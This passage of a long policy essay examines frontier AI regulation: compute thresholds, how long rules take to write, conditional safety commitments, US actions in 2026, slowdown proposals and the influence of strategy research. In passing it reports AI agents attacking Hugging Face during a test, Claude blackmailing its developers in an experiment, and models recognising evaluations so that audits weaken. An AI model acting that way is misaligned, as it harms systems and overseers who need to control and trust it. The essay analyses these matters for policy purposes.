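New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* says the law's final version adopted California's thresholds. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the fuller duties. The European act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

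Company frameworks measure danger more directly, and SB 53 gives them some legal force. Large developers must define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and comply with the frameworks they publish. But they can weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. If a company's compliance framework promises less than its safety policy, the law will enforce only the compliance framework.

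### Too many models, and the wrong ones

In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model thought to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly others would follow.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservative** | About 10 | 61 |
| **Median** | About 30 | 235 |
| **Aggressive** | About 80 | 528 |

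These figures cover only notable models and don't count each fine-tuned version separately, so a regulator could face many more models. A revenue test would reduce the number of companies subject to the fuller duties, though not the number of models each company releases.

Lawmakers could raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. In the median projection those runs grow 4.6-fold a year, so today's largest run would use about 1% as much compute as the largest run three years later (4.6^3 ≈ 97). Only 11 of the models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest, and a rule that covered just those would be much easier to enforce.

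But the cost of training a model with any given dangerous ability keeps falling, so a rising threshold would stop covering dangerous models just as more developers could afford to train them. A fixed threshold would cover more of these models, along with many harmless ones, but would miss any that better algorithms let developers train below it.

Ranking the leading models by compute can also give the wrong order. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5. It is also unclear which compute to count when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Developers often disclose too little for outsiders to calculate a model's compute directly, as Epoch AI found when it tried to list the models above 10^25 FLOP. Regulators therefore depend heavily on developers' own figures.

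### What happens while lawmakers write the rule

Suppose officials take 24 months to write a rule for models that can complete one-hour tasks. If time horizons double every seven months, models will be able to complete tasks about 11 times as long (2^(24/7)) by the time the rule is finished. If time horizons double every four months, the tasks will be 64 times as long (2^(24/4)), which is more than a week and a half of full-time human work.

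Officials could design regulation for future AI capabilities, but they would have to know which rate of progress to plan for. The last column below shows the gap between the two forecasts.

| Time to write the rule | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 |
| **12 months** | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| **24 months** | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |

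Regulators can rely on a rough forecast if a rule takes six months to write, but if it takes two years, they need a much better forecast than anyone can provide.

SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed a rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect about a year and a half after it first passed. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow more than 20-fold in that year and a half. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later.

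A time horizon 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. Some rules also stay useful much longer than others. A duty to report serious incidents will probably still make sense in several years, whereas a list of required tests may be useless by the time it takes effect. Legislators can therefore put lasting duties in the law and let an agency choose the tests and thresholds. Egan and colleagues also want the American government to write contingency plans for particular risks, so that officials can act quickly if one appears.

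### Commitments that wait for a test result

A conditional commitment specifies what a company will do if its model shows a dangerous ability. For example, the company might promise not to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons until it has safeguards that reliably block such requests. People who disagree about timelines can still support such commitments, because sceptics don't expect the condition to be met for a long time.

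In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson see companies' responsible scaling policies partly as agreements of this kind between people with different views of AI safety. They also suggest that the policies might constrain companies, but consider this the most speculative of their three reasons for supporting the policies.

Conditional commitments still require some forecasting. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and would need nine months to build the safeguards. A dangerous ability could appear just after a test, so the company needs a warning sign 12 months ahead. If the ability can be measured by a time horizon that doubles every four months, the company should start work when the horizon is one eighth of the length considered dangerous. If the safeguards already exist, it can wait until the horizon is about 60% of that length.

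The company could instead promise to stop developing its models until the safeguards are ready. It would then not need to predict how fast the models will improve, but the promise could be very expensive to keep, especially if rivals kept developing theirs.

All this depends on good tests. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 33% chance of catching five out of five. Repeating the same test may not help much, because it may miss the same ability each time. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* predicts that current methods of auditing alignment will work less well as models get better at recognising evaluations.

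Companies also have an incentive to pass their own tests. Barnard and Robertson compare this problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and to the credit ratings issued before the financial crisis. Evaluators inside a company are harder to mislead because they can see how it trains its models as well as how the finished ones perform. But a company can still hide bad results if it controls what the evaluators see or publish. IAPS therefore wants the contracts to meet conditions that would let outsiders trust the evaluators' work.

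### What the United States did in 2026

An executive order in June called for a voluntary system that would give the American government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said it didn't create a licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

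The export-control episode shows that a government can act within days when it already has the legal power. That speed is useful in an emergency, but companies can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying them consistently. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was still keeping the details of the framework secret.

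In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they know the standards. They can use the time to learn how each company works.

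Access before release also comes late if the main danger is inside the company. IAPS notes that developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. During that time, a model could be helping to build its successor. California and New York require summaries of internal risks, usually every three months, but a company may have trained another model before the next summary is due.

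### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wanted it now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, but that an extra year or two would be much more useful now.

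Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones. In late November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on both AI improving itself and the general pace of progress. He still opposed a full pause. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline would let the government block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a successor. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

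A waiting period would matter most if progress became very fast. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The first four generations would take about 11 months, and the next four only about three weeks. With a 90-day wait before each new model could work on its successor, the first four would take about 20 months and the next four more than a year. Officials wouldn't have to predict when an intelligence explosion would start, because the rule would slow it whenever it came.

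However, a company could keep improving an older model during the wait, or call a major advance a minor update, so the law would have to define "new model" carefully. It also would not bind developers in other countries. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A ban would remove the need to choose a safe pace, but someone would still have to identify which training runs might produce a superintelligence, preferably before they finished.

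### OpenAI's measure of progress

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting shared limits with log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text that actually came next, the score over N pieces is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N).

Lower scores are better. A score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options (e^0.99). A score of 0.76 reduces that to 2.1 options.

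On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants companies to agree not to pass a set score until they meet a specific safety goal, such as finding a new way to monitor models when reading their written reasoning no longer works. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

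Its big advantage over a compute threshold is that the score improves when developers find better training methods, even if they use no more chips. But it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from models learning to reason before answering. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed all of it.

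Companies also use different data and split text into pieces in different ways, so their scores aren't usually comparable. Microsoft could report 0.819 for one of its models only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and split text in the same way. Companies now try to get the lowest score they can, but under a legal limit they might prefer their models to look worse than they are, for example by training them on less of the kind of text in the test.

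Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to choose the limit. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. Companies that stopped at an agreed score would not know whether they had stopped in time.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look very similar. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours. Six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the subscribers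 treated the executives' public support as evidence of an illegal agreement.

Critics with quite different politics distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the rules would burden new companies much more than Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing the slowdown is winning.

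Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Slower companies could catch up under a cap on capability, while a limit on how fast every company can improve would preserve the leader's lead. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws already spares small companies the most expensive duties, but it wouldn't help them much if regulators made it harder to train a competitive model.

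The simplest solution to the antitrust problem is for Congress to set the limits, so that companies obey a law instead of agreeing among themselves. Amodei also prefers legislation, but in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* he argues that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take too long. Regulators could reduce the antitrust risk by saying which safety discussions are legal and attending the meetings. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

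Governments also show little sign of wanting a general slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, and that China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later White House Accord commits companies to better internal controls and outside audits. These measures would be useful for a future slowdown but don't require one.

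### Whether the pieces add up to a strategy

Supporters of gradual regulation can point out that these rules build much of what a larger plan would need. Officials learn from incident reports what is going wrong, auditors learn how AI companies work, and agencies gain staff who understand the technology. Plan A and Freedom of Action both depend on such people and information. The rules are also becoming easier to combine. New York copied several of California's definitions, and IAPS has designed a single way to report internal risks that would suit both states and the European code of practice.

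The opposite worry is that the pieces might lock in a bad strategy. SB 53 requires California to collect reports about dangerous models but doesn't let officials stop such a model. If frontier laws mainly require companies to publish documents, the country will have better records but will still be following the acceleration strategy. Legislators who think they have dealt with the problem may be slower to do more. This would be especially harmful if Congress passed a weak federal law that prevented states from passing stronger ones, which is why Amodei and Mowshowitz both want federal safety rules to be a minimum.

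There is also a good case against a single strategy. If one federal threshold had a 40% chance of missing a dangerous model, three independent thresholds, each with the same 40% chance, would have only a 6.4% chance of all missing it (0.4^3). States could also try different duties and copy the ones that worked. Illinois, for example, will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027, while California and New York rely more on companies' own reports.

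But the present rules are much less varied than this argument needs. California and New York use the same 10^26 threshold and the same revenue test, so a model that falls outside one state's law for either reason also falls outside the other's. Shared definitions save companies a lot of paperwork, but they also make both states rely on the same forecast. The states would get more protection if they kept their reporting forms alike but used different triggers, such as compute in one and research spending or test results in the other.

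Varied triggers can help officials notice danger, but states acting separately can't decide how the country should respond. If officials learned from California's reports that a model was escaping human control, someone would need the authority to stop it everywhere and a plan for similar models in other countries. Congress could grant that authority and adopt a plan in advance, without first agreeing on a strategy for everything else.

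## Whether strategy research changes decisions

A plan written in advance helps in a crisis only if the people in charge know about it and are willing to use it. Strategists can cite cases where their ideas reached companies and governments, but officials can read a paper and then do what they would have done anyway. A claim of influence therefore needs a record connecting the research to the decision and a reason to doubt other explanations.

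### Claimed successes

80,000 Hours says that big-picture research has a track record of influence, and gives several examples.

| Idea | Where it spread | What suggests a link | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems might deserve moral consideration | Anthropic's agenda, and discussions at other AI companies | Early work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom | Chatbots that talk about feelings would have raised the question anyway |
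| Future generations matter when people compare global problems | Research on which problems to prioritise | Early work by Will MacAskill and Toby Ord | Economists had long debated how much future people should count |
| The welfare of wild animals may be a huge problem | A small research field | Early work by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng | Growing concern about animals in general |
| The world needs institutions for existential risks | A major United Nations report | Ord advised the Secretary-General's office and contributed to the report | Many other people wanted AI regulation |

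The work on future generations and wild animals mostly influenced other researchers. That may matter eventually, but it can happen without anyone in power deciding anything differently.

AI welfare is a better example because Anthropic changed its agenda. Still, the table shows only that the research came first. A memo from Anthropic crediting the research, or an account by whoever approved the work, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the research might only have led Anthropic to act sooner. If Anthropic would have started two years later without it, the research deserves credit for only those two years of AI welfare work.

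The United Nations case has the clearest link between research and policy. The Secretary-General's office invited Ord to advise it after he wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. The report's proposals resemble his and include AI regulation, new international institutions and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. However, governments can ignore the report's recommendations.

80,000 Hours also describes an example with a much worse outcome. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted imminent global famine. President Nixon then set up a commission on population growth, many Indian states required sterilisation for access to water, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The famine forecast was badly wrong and the policies did great harm. The book can't fully explain these policies, since India had run a national family planning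 programme since 1952. But anyone who counts the United Nations report as a success because the research came first should count forced sterilisation as a possible failure for the same reason.

### Crisis games

Games let researchers test their ideas on people who have government experience or may one day need it. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of games for policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners. In a "Day After" exercise, players act as the president's senior national security officials. Someone playing the National Security Advisor presents a crisis caused by advances in AI. The players work out what it means, discuss options prepared by their staffs, and recommend what the president should do.

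RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In its first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

Players first had to judge whether these claims were true, and they wanted the government to get much better at this. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and discussed giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed most about what to fear: those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety would give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI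 would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

RAND ran its Societal Warfare scenario in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might have to respond to the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

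A group that can't work out who is responsible for a response has found a real gap in its plans, which is useful whether or not the scenario ever happens. The disagreement in Two Moonshots is also useful, because it shows that officials could accept the same intelligence and still recommend opposite policies.

Like the war games used to test Plan A's ideas, these games can't show how likely a scenario is, because RAND decided in advance that China would attack. Players also can't establish facts about people who aren't playing. They concluded that the Chinese messages succeeded because the public already distrusted the government and AI companies, but nobody tested the messages on the public. The players' own behaviour is also hard to generalise from, because there were only seven games. A problem that came up in all seven might still arise in only 65% of such games, since 0.65^7 is about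 5%.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example of a war game that commanders should have taken more seriously. In a Japanese game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a player representing the Americans had their fleet wait to the north and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the Japanese lost the battle. People remember this game because the surprise came true, and they forget the many that predicted nothing. But it shows that finding a weakness achieves little unless someone changes the plan. RAND recommends emergency playbooks, faster ways to identify attackers and clearer leadership across federal and state agencies. If an agency adopted one of these and credited a game, that would be good evidence that the games affect decisions.

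### AI 2027 in Washington

About a million people visited the AI 2027 scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and video versions have had millions of views. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times. In a later interview, the American vice president, JD Vance, told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

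The blogger SE Gyges, whose criticisms appear in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, thinks this answer shows that the scenario completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. A commenter replied that Washington had been preoccupied with competition with China for more than a decade, so getting the vice president not to reject a pause outright was a remarkable success for one piece of writing. Both readings are possible because nobody recorded what Vance would have said before he read the scenario, so we can't tell from his answer whether it changed his mind or in which direction.

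Officials' actions after AI 2027 came out are little evidence that it influenced them. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that several members at a House hearing in June 2025 took superintelligence seriously, and that one was preparing a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. But the members quoted were responding to a witness's testimony and to an experiment in which Claude blackmailed its developers. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* recounts that the administration released an action plan the following month called "Winning the AI Race". That plan was at odds with AI 2027, which ends badly if the race continues and better if the United States slows down.

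More than a year later, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Some lawmakers had become much more worried, and the Senate's Republican leader was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks. The newspaper linked the growing calls for action to a former Anthropic researcher's public warning. Amodei's call for a slowdown and the Hugging Face attack probably contributed too. Sanger and Volz still found almost no substantive government response in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, and Trump's main reason for this was China.

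### Plan A and the next crisis

Kokotajlo predicts that an American president will eventually panic about AI, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of the debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. He doesn't expect officials to adopt the plan just because they read it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes Plan A as a minimum standard that politicians' own proposals should beat. This account of how such work could matter is reasonable, because incidents make officials want to act and they are likely to reach for a plan that already exists. But it also makes the work hard to judge, since a plan that will be very useful in 2028 can look the same today as one that nobody will ever use.

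In early reactions to Plan A, several AI safety researchers called it the best plan anyone had written, while Semafor's *View* said it read a bit like a fairy tale. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that most people who discussed the plan wouldn't read it, and would reduce it to a few points such as slowing AI down and making a deal with China. If he is right, officials may remember those points and leave out the verification the plan depends on.

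The AI Futures Project talked to policymakers while developing Plan A, but this shows only that it had access to them. Soon after publication, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly supported it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found this very encouraging, but he didn't say Plan A had caused it. The attack on Hugging Face came around the same time and is at least as good an explanation. After the attack, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the chance of an all-out race from 30% to 20%.

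Forecasters have continued to get invitations to speak to senators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed Ajeya Cotra among the speakers for a bipartisan briefing in September 2026. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he asked for much more transparency and for companies to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half. Both requests fit Plan A's aims, but he mentioned neither the plan nor a deal with China. Senators can accept or reject requests this specific, so it will be easier to see whether the requests had any effect.

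### Ways the work could do harm

Strategists could encourage the race they warn about. SE Gyges argues that readers take AI 2027 as a warning about losing to China, and that it makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique Plan A before publication, thinks the AI Futures Project reinforces a harmful story about a race. He would stress more that nobody wins if everyone loses control of AI. Crisis games may have a similar effect, since Two Moonshots begins by telling players that China is racing.

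Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in AI 2027 that it was a forecast they hoped wouldn't come true. Kokotajlo defends the emphasis on China as a way to start from what policymakers already believe, though he concedes that Ngo may be right. The timing supports part of his defence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to technology executives, one of whom told the incoming President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" months before AI 2027 came out. The scenario therefore didn't create the idea, but it could have strengthened it among undecided people.

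Detailed scenarios can also give readers false confidence. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 to stop readers from treating its date as a firm prediction. Ngo suggested removing the dates from Plan A. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have complained about vagueness, and that a story like this needs dates. Friedman's more serious objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a scenario can't test a plan if it simply assumes the political change the plan requires. He credits the authors for publishing their doubts, including an estimated chance of roughly 48% that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, but only readers who get as far as the supplements will see them.

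Funders may also influence the work. RAND's centre relies partly on philanthropic gifts, but it publishes a list of its donors and says they have no influence over its findings. RAND paid for the Societal Warfare study from its own resources. This eases concern about direct interference, but funders can also shape a field by choosing which questions to fund. Suspicion of funders can itself reduce the work's influence. In September 2026, the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", referring to a movement whose donors support much AI safety research.

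SE Gyges makes a similar charge, calling AI 2027 a story that favours OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, because Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety and was willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to criticise it. SE Gyges replies that someone can leave a company over one disagreement and still share most of its assumptions, which is true of almost any expert who has worked in the industry.

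### Evidence that would justify the cost

Plan A took most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year, but whether it helps or harms matters much more than what it cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that it cost $3 million and that a good international agreement would be worth $1 trillion. The plan would pay for itself if it raised the chance of an agreement by three in a million, which is far too little to measure. But if it also raised the chance of a disastrous race by the same amount, and the race would cost more than $1 trillion, the plan would do more harm than good.

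Researchers could get evidence about which way a paper or game shifts officials' intentions by asking them to write down, both before and after it, what they would do in a crisis. If players became keener to race after Two Moonshots, for example, RAND would have a good reason to change the scenario. These answers would show only stated intentions, so someone should also check a year later what the officials actually did.

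A randomised trial would be better still. Suppose RAND offered a game to 20 agencies, chose ten at random to play now, and let the others play a year later. By the end of that year, suppose six of the first ten had written an emergency plan, but only one of the others had. If the game had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Experts who didn't know which agencies had played could then judge the quality of the plans.

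Researchers can't run a trial on a single large decision, such as a treaty. Before briefing officials, strategists could instead publish a forecast of which decisions they expect to change, and ask outside forecasters how likely each decision is without the briefing. Officials' accounts would also help, especially if they named the option they had favoured before the briefing. Influence is also easier to trace when a proposal is unusual. Many people want AI companies to be more transparent, so a transparency law would be weak evidence of Plan A's influence. Building US data centres in Mongolia is a much more unusual idea, so its adoption would be stronger evidence.
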